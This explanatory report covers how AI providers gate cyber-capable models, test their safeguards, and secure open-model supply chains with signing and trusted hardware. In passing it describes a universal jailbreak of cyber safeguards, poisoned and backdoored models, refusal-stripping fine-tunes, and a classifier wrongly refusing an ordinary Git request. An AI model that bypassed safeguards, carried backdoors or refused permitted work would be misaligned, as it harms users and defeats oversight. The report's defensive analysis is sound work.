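4. If they match, Anthropic returns a short-lived token that lets the scan act as one service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person.

The bank has no permanent Anthropic key to leak. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* adds that customers also have none to create or rotate. OpenAI offers a similar system that can also accept certificates. A thief could still use a stolen token until it expires, and security now depends on the administrator's rules. NHI Mgmt Group, which covers the security of accounts used by machines and programs, points out that an overly broad rule can produce a valid token for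 the wrong program. If the bank's rule accepted any job in its GitHub account, every developer who could start a job there could get a token.

People need a different solution, because they log in from browsers and can fall for fake login pages. OpenAI requires individual members to use a physical security key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for logging in without passwords. The private key never leaves the device, so a fake page collects nothing an attacker can reuse.

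OpenAI also has to know that the private key is inside a physical device. A password manager can create a key pair in software and sync it to every computer its owner uses, and the public key it sends to OpenAI would look no different. FIDO2 addresses this with attestation, which happens when the user first registers the device. The device creates a new key pair for the account and sends OpenAI the public key with a statement of the device's make and model. It signs the statement with a different private key, which the manufacturer installed at the factory. After verifying the signature, OpenAI can tell whether that model is FIDO2-certified and whether it prevents private keys from being copied out.

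The check at registration also shows OpenAI that the private key can't leave the device, so each valid signature at a later login means that someone has the device, though the owner may have lent it. OpenAI's guide lists two TrustKey models of physical key as ineligible.

A strong login doesn't help much if an attacker can bypass it by claiming to have forgotten the password. Members must therefore turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. Someone who loses their devices must use a saved recovery key and then wait 48 hours. If they lose their recovery keys as well, they may never get back into the account, because OpenAI's support staff can't override the system.

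These requirements are recent. OpenAI gave existing individual members of Daybreak until 1 October 2026 to meet its requirements. Anthropic's stricter rules for Defense Access take effect on 15 December 2026, when it will ban all long-lived API keys and require phishing-resistant login, such as with a FIDO2 key. Organisations that apply to OpenAI follow a separate process, and those with Daybreak Red must have their staff log in through the company's own sign-on system.

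Applicants for Anthropic's upper tiers must confirm that they replace API keys at least every seven days, but the Console instructions require them to turn API keys off. The seven-day rule may be meant for customers who use Claude through other platforms.

Software checks some of the promises that applicants make. The Console shows which requirements each workspace meets and keeps the workspace inactive until it meets them all. Anthropic can check API keys this way because it can see them in its own system, but it can't check background checks on staff, so it still relies on the customer's word for those.

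### Taking access away

A provider can withdraw hosted access without the user's cooperation, because the user's next request has to pass the provider's checks. OpenAI may automatically suspend access to its cyber models if suspicious activity on its API crosses certain thresholds, and requests then return the error `cyber_policy`. Customers who think this is a mistake can ask support to restore access before a seven-day period ends.

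A company can attach a `safety_identifier`, a code for the individual user, to each request it sends to OpenAI. If an employee then makes suspicious requests, OpenAI may suspend only that employee, after human review and warnings, whereas without the codes the whole organisation can lose access. For customers with zero data retention, an additional check can block a single suspicious request, sometimes partway through the answer.

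People can also lose access for reasons other than misuse. An individual can lose access to Daybreak by turning off Advanced Account Security, removing their last qualifying hardware key, or changing to an ineligible plan. Correcting the setting doesn't restore access. Users who lost it over account security must verify their identity again, and may not get it back. OpenAI has also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. Anthropic can remove access for serving customers without approval or for other activity that breaks its policies.

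Administrators will more often remove access for ordinary reasons, such as a tester leaving the company. OpenAI estimates that changes take up to about 15 minutes to apply to an API project and about 10 minutes for a workspace. That is quick for routine administration, but a program that sends a request every ten seconds would get another 90 answers in 15 minutes. An administrator who suspects that a key has been stolen would do better to cancel it as well as change the project's settings.

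Revoking access doesn't take back anything the user has already received. An exploit script keeps working after its author loses access to the model, and so does anyone else's copy. With OpenAI, the user doesn't even need a saved copy, because losing access to Daybreak leaves the ChatGPT account and its old conversations in place.

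## How much do the tiers change what a user can do?

Anthropic tested the effect of its tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same ten hacking challenges under different tiers' settings. For users outside the Cyber Verification Program, the safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. Under the settings for Red Team Access, the model did about as well as with no safeguards.

### The test

The challenges came from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark in which a model has to carry out an attack over many steps. Irregular, which tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, argues that a model may manage each step separately but fail to combine them. It bases its scenarios on real incidents but builds new simulated networks for them, and keeps them private, so that a model can't succeed from memory. The model may have to work out which stolen password opens which machine, or win over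 a simulated employee.

Opus 5.5 had five attempts at each challenge, for 50 trials per tier. Help Net Security reported the results for the first three settings in this table, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gave the rate without safeguards.

| Setting | Blocked trials | Completed trials |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the programme | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
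| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point in the trial | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

The 67.6% figure can't come from 50 trials, because 67.6% of 50 is 33.8, so Anthropic presumably ran more attempts without safeguards. The figure is better read as an upper limit for Specialized Access, because that tier removes almost all restrictions but not every one, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. ETV Bharat treats the figure as the tier's actual result.

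Under Defense Access, the model completed all four trials that the safeguards did not block. Under Red Team Access, it failed 16 trials that were not blocked either. The four successes may have been easy tasks that the model finished before a classifier reacted, but four trials are too few to tell. If each trial had a 68% chance of success, the model would complete all four about one time in five.

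The 46 blocked trials may also have given an attacker something useful. The success rate includes only finished attacks, but a trial that the safeguards stopped near the end could already have produced a stolen password or a working tool.

### How far the results can be trusted

A model can fail all 50 trials even if its true success rate is above zero. If the rate were 6%, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%. Statisticians commonly reject an assumed rate if it makes the observed result that unlikely. The test is therefore good evidence against rates above about 6%, but not against lower ones.

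Even that calculation assumes that the 50 trials are independent. The five attempts at each challenge presumably start from the same instructions, and a classifier that blocks those instructions once will probably block them again. In the extreme case where all five attempts always end the same way, Anthropic has in effect tested only ten prompts, and it couldn't rule out that a quarter of similar challenges would get through.

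The result for Defense Access has the same weakness. If all four successes came from one challenge, the tier may barely restrict one kind of attack while completely blocking the other nine, and a defender would want to know which kind.

The match between 68% and 67.6% is partly luck, since 50 independent trials only narrow the Red Team rate to between about 54% and 79%. The absence of any blocks is stronger evidence that the safeguards made little difference. But the ten challenges probably included none of the work that Red Team Access still blocks, such as deploying ransomware. If so, the results can't show what an organisation gains by moving up to Specialized Access.

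Anthropic also tested only Opus 5.5, although every tier includes Mythos models. The trade site SecurityWeek reported that an earlier model, Opus 5, scored considerably lower than Mythos 5 at developing exploits, and that Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. If the newer models differ in the same way, a Red Team member using Mythos could probably complete more than 34 of the 50 trials. Irregular acknowledges that a simulated network can't fully reproduce real defences or the people behind them. The success rates therefore don't predict how often a real attack would succeed, and the differences between tiers are more informative.

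The test's largest gap is that it used plain requests, while a real attacker who is blocked is likely to try to get around the block. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT‑5.5's cyber safeguards, one that works across many requests, after about six hours of expert effort. OpenAI replied that it had added mitigations. This finding doesn't give a rate for Opus 5.5, which another company makes, but it suggests that the zero in the table describes users who don't try very hard. Six hours of skilled work would deter many amateurs, but not a criminal group that expects to make money from the attack.

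For ordinary requests, the safeguards provide most of the protection up to and including Defense Access. Somebody who lies their way into that tier gets help with malware analysis, but the classifiers still stop most attempts at a complete attack. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 8.5 times as many attacks. Safety at that tier depends almost entirely on admitting the right people, apart from whatever monitoring catches later. That makes it more serious that Anthropic takes the applicant's word that they have permission to test each target.

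### Defenders blocked by mistake

A freelance penetration tester can't go above Defense Access. Even with a client's permission for a simulated attack, the tester would work under the settings that blocked 46 of 50 trials. Under Anthropic's rules, those blocks are correct.

CyScenarioBench contains attacks, so it can't show how often Defense Access interrupts the work it is supposed to allow. Measuring that would take a set of ordinary defensive tasks, such as analysing malware samples or checking whether a patch holds, and a count of how many the classifiers block. Anthropic's help page gives no figure for how often this happens.

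*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives an example of a mistaken block. Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer takes a step such as saving a change to a project. The tool refused, displayed a message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, and directed him to the application form for the Cyber Verification Program. The classifier may have reacted because attackers can abuse scripts that run automatically, but millions of programmers use Git and have reason to understand its settings.

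Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. If Fable 5's classifiers interrupted 100 requests, Opus 5's would interrupt about 15. The other 85 interruptions were not necessarily all mistakes. Anthropic allowed Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, so some of the reduction could reflect looser rules rather than better classifiers. Still, a cut of that size suggests that the stricter settings interrupted a lot of work that Anthropic was willing to permit.

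In Claude's own apps, a request that triggers Opus 5's cyber classifiers goes to the older Opus 4.8, according to SecurityWeek. If the classifiers flag a request by mistake, the user may still get a usable answer from the weaker model. That is less harmful than a refusal but harder to notice and count.

### What Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic's evidence that wider access helps defenders comes largely from Project Glasswing. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these have received a high or critical severity rating.

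The partner figure comes from a survey. According to ETV Bharat, it rests on 33 reports, organisations classified their findings differently, and Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. Punto Informatico describes the 33 as organisations. If that is right, about one in six of the roughly 200 partners supplied data, and multiplying by five is roughly equivalent to assuming that the others found nearly as much on average. That assumption seems generous, because about 150 partners joined only in June and had two months to search instead of four, and partners with a lot to report may have been more likely to answer.

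Finding a flaw only protects people once someone repairs it. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches, apparently for the partners' and Anthropic's findings combined, which would be about 7% of the 134,500 total. The true figure must be higher, because fewer than half of the reports included a patch count. It may not be much higher, though, since organisations often omitted the count because they were still making repairs.

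Open-source software has done worse on the public record. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models find in that software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared two versions of the ledger and found that between early September and 2 November, the number of findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966, while the number marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the 217 as the result of the whole project, but the ledger appears to leave out the flaws that partners found in their own systems, so the 217 doesn't contradict the figure of 9,300.

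The ledger probably undercounts repairs too. VulnCheck, a security company, has traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, and developers usually publish an entry only when a fix is ready. Only two of the 442 flaws are known to have been used in real attacks. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but timely repairs could also explain the low number.

VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to answer. The ledger lists 94.2% of assessed findings as genuine. But when Anthropic's scanner sent 34 reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl may define vulnerabilities more strictly than other projects, and a rejected report can still describe a harmless bug. Each rejected report still took up a maintainer's time,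 which was already scarce in May. By then developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had disclosed, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

Partners with their own engineers could act faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In its first update on the project, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had included more than five times the usual number of patches. Access to a stronger model seems to help most when the organisation that finds a flaw can also repair it.

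It is hard to tell how much of this benefit came from access itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners could search on a scale that many would not have paid for. The 271 flaws in Firefox were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with the older Opus 4.6, but this is only a rough comparison between the models because the two versions of the browser had different code.

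That advantage was large in the spring but has since narrowed. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5, which users can access without joining the programme, finds vulnerabilities at close to the rate of Mythos 5. Opus 5's safeguards still block penetration testing and exploit writing, however. A team that only wants to find flaws in its own source code now gains much less from a tier than a team that has to prove an attacker could exploit them.

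## What does a signature on a model prove?

A security team can avoid access tiers by downloading an open-weight model, but then it has to trust the files. They probably came from a model hub, a website where people publish models and where each model's description is whatever the uploader wrote. A signature can show who approved the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it is no evidence that the model is safe.

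### Attacks on open models

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that open models carry serious supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. A model's supply chain is everything that goes into it and everyone who handles it, from the training data and software to the hub that distributes it. The paper focuses on the rest of the chain because researchers had already studied poisoned training data at length.

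Some of its cases were real attacks. Researchers found over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, a popular hub for sharing models. Some model formats can run code when the file loads, so opening such a model may be enough to infect a computer. Attackers also used names that made their models look like the work of well-known organisations. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. Other cases only showed what an attacker could do. One group uploaded a model designed to give false answers on chosen topics, and another found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers upload models under other people's names.

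Impersonation has continued since. A fake OpenAI model reached 244,000 downloads before its removal in May 2026, according to *OOSC4 AI Odyssey*, a set of conference slides from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. The count may include automated downloads, so it doesn't show how many people ran the model.

Meiklejohn and colleagues marked eight points in the chain where an attacker could step in. Signing with a public log covers only two of them, the upload of a modified model and the hub itself. It wouldn't have stopped the ByteDance intern, who interfered before there was a finished model to sign. The researchers called signing a first step. To the objection that even this is premature, because the tools keep changing and any workable solution would cost too much, they answered that hubs can adopt signing without changes to training software and that the method is cheap enough for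 large models.

### From three files to one signature

The method is now a published format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), after the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as suitable for models of any type and size. Suppose Heron, an invented laboratory, wants to publish a model made of three files. Its signing tool does the following.

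1. It hashes each file. Shortened to four characters, the invented hashes are 7c1e for `config.json`, b205 for `tokenizer.json` and 3fa9 for `model.safetensors`, which holds the weights.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, with a fixed order and layout so that the same files always produce the same text.
3. It writes the manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a standard format for claims about software, and the statement pairs each file's path with its hash and identifies the claim as a model signature.
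4. It signs the statement with Heron's private key and puts the statement and signature together in a DSSE, or Dead Simple Signing Envelope.
5. It adds what a recipient will need for the check, such as Heron's certificate, and saves everything as a small separate file called a Sigstore bundle.

The recipient's tool first checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the files on the recipient's disk and compares the results with the signed list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this on a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model. After signing the model, the user deletes its configuration file and runs the check again, and it fails with the message "Signature mismatch".

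The bundle is a separate file, so the model's own files stay unchanged and publishers don't need a new version of every model format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this approach because the number of formats keeps growing.

Signing a single manifest, rather than each file separately, prevents an attacker from combining the tokenizer from one release with the weights from another. The tokenizer turns text into the numbers that the model takes as input, so a mismatched pair could behave in ways that Heron never tested. If Heron signed each file separately, both signatures would still be valid.

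The manifest also has to include the small files. Many models come with a template that arranges the user's message and any standing instructions before the model processes them, and an attacker who edits the template can change the model's behaviour without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works because publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and not templates and other metadata. Signing and checking every file in the release prevents this attack.

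A hash function such as SHA-256 reads a file from start to finish, so hashing a very large file uses only one processor core. To speed this up, the signing tool can cut the file into pieces and list a hash for each piece in the single manifest that Heron signs. A 140-gigabyte weight file cut into 1-gigabyte pieces has 140 hashes, which many cores can compute at the same time.

The time that checking a model adds to its delivery depends largely on when the check happens. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured this for KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of servers. Hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, but hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%. The first figure weakens the objection that signing adds too much overhead. But a check during download can't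 detect later changes to the files, so CoSAI suggests ideally checking again just before the model loads.

### Connecting a key to a name

A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the manifest. OMS supports several ways to link that key to a name.

An organisation can use a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain name. Certificates are issued by a certificate authority, and a large company may run its own authority. The organisation has to keep the private key secret for as long as recipients accept the certificate, because a thief who copies the key can sign in the organisation's name, as attackers have done with ordinary software.

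A publisher can also use a key pair without a certificate. Recipients then have to get the public key from the publisher in a trustworthy way and remember whose it is. That is easy for two teams in the same company but hard for a publisher with thousands of users it has never met, especially if it needs to replace the key.

The third option, keyless signing, comes from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The signer still uses a key, but only for a few minutes:

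1. An engineer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. An automated training job can use its own machine identity instead.
2. The signing tool creates a new key pair.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log.
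5. Rekor records the event and returns a proof, which goes into the bundle. Nobody needs the private key again.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, recipients can check the signature long after the certificate has expired. The log entry includes a timestamp, so they can confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

Rekor's proof relies on a Merkle tree, in which hashes summarise other hashes. With eight entries, the log hashes each entry, then combines the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one, called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, Rekor supplies the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The recipient combines these with the hash of entry 3 and should get the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with a billion entries needs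 about 30. Anyone who kept an earlier root can also check that nobody has rewritten the older entries.

The log can't prevent misuse of a stolen login. If an attacker takes over a Heron engineer's Google account and signs a poisoned model, the signature is valid and the bundle passes every check. But to get a proof from Rekor, the attacker has to leave a public entry under the engineer's name, so Heron can discover the attack if someone checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing library, tells signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A small publisher that never does this gets much less protection.

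### Knowing which name to expect

Anyone who follows Red Hat's demonstration ends up with a valid signature, in their own name, on a model that IBM made. A tool that accepted any valid signature would accept a model from anybody with a Google account, so the recipient has to know in advance who should have signed. To check a keyless signature, the user must give Sigstore's tool the expected account and its login provider. The documentation explains that verification has "no sensible defaults".

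Whoever uploaded the fake OpenAI model could have signed it too. A user who already knew which identity OpenAI signs with would have rejected it, but one who copied the expected identity from the fake model's page would have accepted it. Publishers need to announce their signing identity somewhere an impostor can't edit, and users need to check it there.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* illustrates two limits of relying on a publisher's own catalogue. Customers who follow its instructions download the model, signature and certificate from services belonging to NGC, NVIDIA's model catalogue. An attacker who controlled all of those services could replace all three. A customer who saved the certificate earlier, or compared it with a copy from another source, would notice the change. NVIDIA also shows the catalogue's "Signed" badge on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature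 is good evidence that NVIDIA published that copy, but the customer has to trust NVIDIA that it matches what Meta released.

*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry summit in September 2024 called it an open problem to verify that a downloaded model came from its claimed author. Signing now solves that problem, but only for publishers that sign their models and make their identity known.

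### What passes the check

Suppose a bank downloads Heron's three files and has the right identity for Heron. The table shows what the check would catch.

| What happened | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody changed one byte of the weights after signing | Fails | The weights now hash to e81d, and the signed list has 3fa9 |
| An attacker changed the weights and signed the new set with another account | Fails | The signature is valid, but the name isn't Heron's |
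| Somebody poisoned the model before Heron signed it | Passes | Heron signed the poisoned files |
| The hub offers version 1 as the newest, although version 2 fixed a serious flaw | Passes | Heron did sign version 1 |
| Heron trained the model to write malware and signed it | Passes | The files are exactly what Heron released |

Heron can reduce the risk of poisoning by signing early. CoSAI recommends signing as close as possible to the model's creation, because an insider could alter the files between the end of training and publication. If Heron signs again at publication, it can compare the two manifests and find any change made in between. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, so its published signature alone can't reveal an earlier change. Neither signature helps if the training data was poisoned.

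The old version passes because a signature doesn't expire when a newer version comes out. The log may show that Heron signed version 1 in March, but the bank can't tell from that entry whether version 2 exists. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe support digest pinning, in which the operator records the hash of the exact release it wants and the system refuses anything else. That would stop a hub from switching the bank back to version 1, but the bank would still have to find out about version 2 and update the recorded hash.

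The signature on the malware model works as intended. CoSAI bases its guidance on what it calls the claimant model, in which a named party makes a claim and recipients decide whether to believe that party. If the party turns out to have lied, they can stop trusting it. But Heron hasn't lied, and a criminal who wants the malware model would welcome proof that it is genuine, while a machine that rejects unsigned files would still run it.

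### The copies people actually run

Many users run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. Quantising stores each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller computer. It also creates new files with new hashes, so the developer's signature does not cover them. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a third party usually makes the copy. That third party can sign it, but somebody who had inserted a backdoor could produce an equally valid signature.

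A better check would be to repeat the conversion from the signed weights and compare the results. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised copies, of which 198 had model files they could assess. The original weights and any data used to guide the conversion were available for 148 of these. But none of the 198 recorded the full software environment used for the conversion, so nobody could repeat it from the record alone.

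The environment matters because computers round numbers differently. For example, 1.2 × 1.2 + 0.02 comes to 1.4 if a processor rounds to one decimal place after every step, but 1.5 if it rounds only at the end. During quantisation, such differences can change which values the program stores, so two honest people can get different files from the same weights.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories. They matched one using only the published instructions and inputs. They matched seven, down to the last bit, after adding the compiler setting that controls this rounding and the list of the precision used for each part of each model. All four repositories came from the same publisher, so the success rate elsewhere could be lower. The missing information was small and easy to publish, and fixing the compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality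 in the one model they tested.

If repeating the conversion produces a matching file, this shows that the conversion was done as claimed. But if the original weights contain a backdoor designed to survive conversion or appear during it, repeating the conversion will reproduce the backdoor too.

### Signed claims about how a model was made

Publishers can sign more than a list of files. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, which the table applies to Heron.

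| Kind of claim | Example | What the recipient still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | These are the hashes of the files in Heron's model | That Heron's account and files were secure when it signed |
| Provenance | This training job produced the model from this code and this dataset | The system that recorded the job, and the quality of the code and data |
| Property | The model scored 91% on this test | Whoever ran the test |

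The main framework for provenance in ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which grades how rigorously a project builds and documents its software. A provenance record identifies the system that built a file and the inputs it used. Suppose Heron announces that all its models come from one training service and one code repository. If an attacker stole an engineer's login and signed a model on a laptop, the model would have the right name, but the bank could reject it because its provenance would be wrong. Heron could also use provenance records to identify which models to withdraw if it discovered that a dataset was poisoned.

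Sigstore has a separate project that generates SLSA records for models trained through GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. In those cases, evidence of how the model was trained can come from an outside company's system. A laboratory that trains a large model on its own cluster may have to supply that evidence itself.

In ordinary software, outsiders can sometimes check a provenance record by rebuilding the program. Liu and Tsai note that over 96% of packages for one release of Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical in continuous rebuilding tests. But repeating a large model's training run would cost roughly as much as the first one, and differences in rounding could still produce different weights.

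Heron could also put the hash of its training data in the provenance record, which would stop it from quietly substituting another dataset later. Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed using structures such as Merkle trees to let a developer prove whether a particular item was in the committed dataset without publishing the rest. A novelist could then ask for proof that her book wasn't in it, but Heron could train on the book and leave it out of the dataset it commits to. Methods exist for proving that a model came from certain data, but in 2025 none had been shown to be practical at the scale of large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) found no efficient way to tie signed records of training data to the models derived from them.

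A signed test score has similar limits. The signature prevents anyone from changing 91% to 95% afterwards and identifies who made the claim. Heron could still have trained on the test questions, or run the test ten times and reported the best result. CoSAI's approach lets other parties sign separate claims about the same model, so an independent tester could sign a score, which would be better evidence than one from Heron.

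OMS can include information beyond the file hashes, but in 2025 its developers still described signed model cards and provenance as future additions. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes a chain of signed records running from the training data to each answer a model gives. Sharif notes that Sigstore's signatures cover stored model files but not the training data or the outputs.

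### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and calls itself the first major model hub to do so. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library on 4 April. The OMS specification followed in June, and CoSAI approved its guidance recommending the format in September. Google and NVIDIA employees worked on both the format and the guidance, so these steps are not fully independent of one another.

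The large open hubs have moved more slowly. In April, Google (2025) planned to build the library into the process for uploading models to hubs. Sigstore suggested that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face could verify signatures on upload, sign unsigned models, and display the result on the model's page. OpenSSF has since presented work involving Kaggle and Sigstore as an example for other hubs.

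Neither Hugging Face nor Kaggle appears to sign or verify every model by default as of late 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In August, *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reported that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a complete release. Kliukovkin found in July that even though NVIDIA signs its models, operators still have to set up signature checks for the models their servers download. Red Hat ships a tool that checks signatures before a model starts on a cluster, but only for workloads the operator has marked for checking.

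Optional signing has a poor record. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with GPG, an older tool that requires them to manage their own keys, but fewer than 2% of models used it, according to studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. The main Python package index dropped support for optional signatures, many of which nobody could verify. Maven Central, a major source of Java packages, by contrast requires signatures. Keyless signing should help because publishers don't have to manage keys, but the comparison suggests that most won't sign until a hub requires it or does it for them.

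Automatic signing by hubs would protect less than signing by developers. If Hugging Face signed each model on arrival, users could detect changes after the upload, but they could not tell whether the uploader was the developer or whether the files had changed on the way. A hub that verifies developers' signatures and shows a badge avoids that problem. But most users would probably rely on the badge instead of checking the signature themselves, and a compromised hub could put the same badge on an altered model.

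## Can signing or encryption control a model on someone else's machine?

A signature gives information to whoever checks it. It doesn't restrict what people can run unless the machine refuses files that fail the check, and whoever controls the machine can usually turn that refusal off. Suppose a bank sets its servers to reject any model without a valid signature from Heron, the invented laboratory. The bank's engineers can't change the settings, so they can run only models that Heron has signed, but the bank can remove the restriction.

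CoSAI leaves recipients to enforce their own rules about which signers to trust. That suits a bank that wants to protect itself from bad models, but it doesn't help Heron keep its model away from the bank. A phone manufacturer can enforce signatures against the phone's user because it controls what the phone will load. But most people run models on general-purpose computers, where the owner can install software that doesn't check signatures.

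### Gated downloads

Developers who publish weights can still make people register before downloading them. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address with the model's author, who can also ask them other questions and require them to accept a licence. Meta's *Hugging Face* guide says that applicants for its Llama models fill in a form, accept the licence and wait for a review that can take a few days.

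Many gates have no review. When an organisation gates a whole collection of models, Hugging Face approves everyone who agrees to share their contact details, unless the organisation switches to manual review. An email address is also much weaker evidence of identity than the passport Anthropic asks for, since anyone can open a new email account in a few minutes.

After approval, the user creates an access token, a secret string tied to their account, and gives it to the download program. Hugging Face checks that the account has permission and sends the files. The author gets a list of accounts that requested the model. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* says owners of gated datasets can download this list as a report. The list could help an author warn users about a flaw or show that somebody accepted the licence. It doesn't show who else has the files. Hugging Face approves individuals rather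 than organisations, so one approved employee may download a model that hundreds of colleagues then use.

A download gate can't restrict the use of a model once someone has a copy. Exoscale, a European cloud company, needs a customer's Hugging Face token to import a gated model, but then runs the model from its own stored copy. If the model's author later withdrew the customer's access, that copy would presumably keep working.

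In late February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download them. Solaiman had just warned that approved recipients could share files this way. A signature would not have prevented the leak. Meta sent takedown requests to some websites that hosted the weights or tools for getting them, but it couldn't delete the copies people already had.

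Like quantising, fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) stops its signature from matching. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model from Heron and fine-tunes it on medical notes, Heron's signature doesn't cover the changed weights. CoSAI asks anyone who makes a derived model to sign the new version, and describes chains of signatures that link it to the original. The hospital has reason to do this because its staff want to know where the model came from.

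Somebody who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing dangerous requests has no such reason. They can leave their version unsigned or sign it under a new name. A hub can't reliably block copies by hash either, since a tiny change to one weight produces a new hash and leaves the model's behaviour almost the same.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

Encryption, unlike a signature, can control a model on someone else's machine, as long as the developer encrypts the weights before anyone else has a readable copy. Suppose Heron wants to sell the bank a model to run on the bank's server without letting the bank copy the weights. The model can't run while its weights are encrypted, so something on that server has to decrypt them.

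The usual solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer whose memory the hardware closes off from everything else, including the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running models this way, and NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar one for servers on a customer's premises. Put together, they would work like this for Heron and the bank:

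1. Heron encrypts the weights, sends the encrypted files to the bank and puts the decryption key on a key server.
2. Heron supplies a loader, a program that decrypts the model and runs it, and tells the key server to expect the loader's hash, say 51fa.
3. The bank starts the loader inside the TEE, and the hardware hashes the software as it starts.
4. The key server sends a random number. The loader creates a new key pair, and the hardware signs a statement containing the random number, the loader's hash and the new public key.
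5. The key server checks the signature and compares the statement with Heron's rules. It refuses if the hash is wrong, the firmware is unexpected or a security feature is off.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's key with the loader's public key and sends it.
7. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The bank can skip a signature check and still have a working model, but if it skips this check, it has only encrypted files. If the bank edited the loader to save the decrypted weights to disk, the loader's hash would change to c09d and the key server would not release the key. The bank could instead let the genuine loader pass the check and then intercept the key server's reply, but it couldn't read the reply without the loader's private key, which stays in protected memory.

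The same arrangement can make an ordinary signature enforceable. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a loader that accepts only programs signed by the company's build system, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. The loader would reject an unsigned program even if an intruder controlled the rest of the server, and an intruder who replaced the loader would not get the key.

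Heron could use this to keep its safeguards on the bank's server. If the loader included a safeguard classifier, removing the classifier would change the hash. In June 2025, Anthropic raised a related possibility for the future, in which the loader would run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier. It described the whole project as early research. An open-weight model can't have comparable protection, because its users can choose their own loader.

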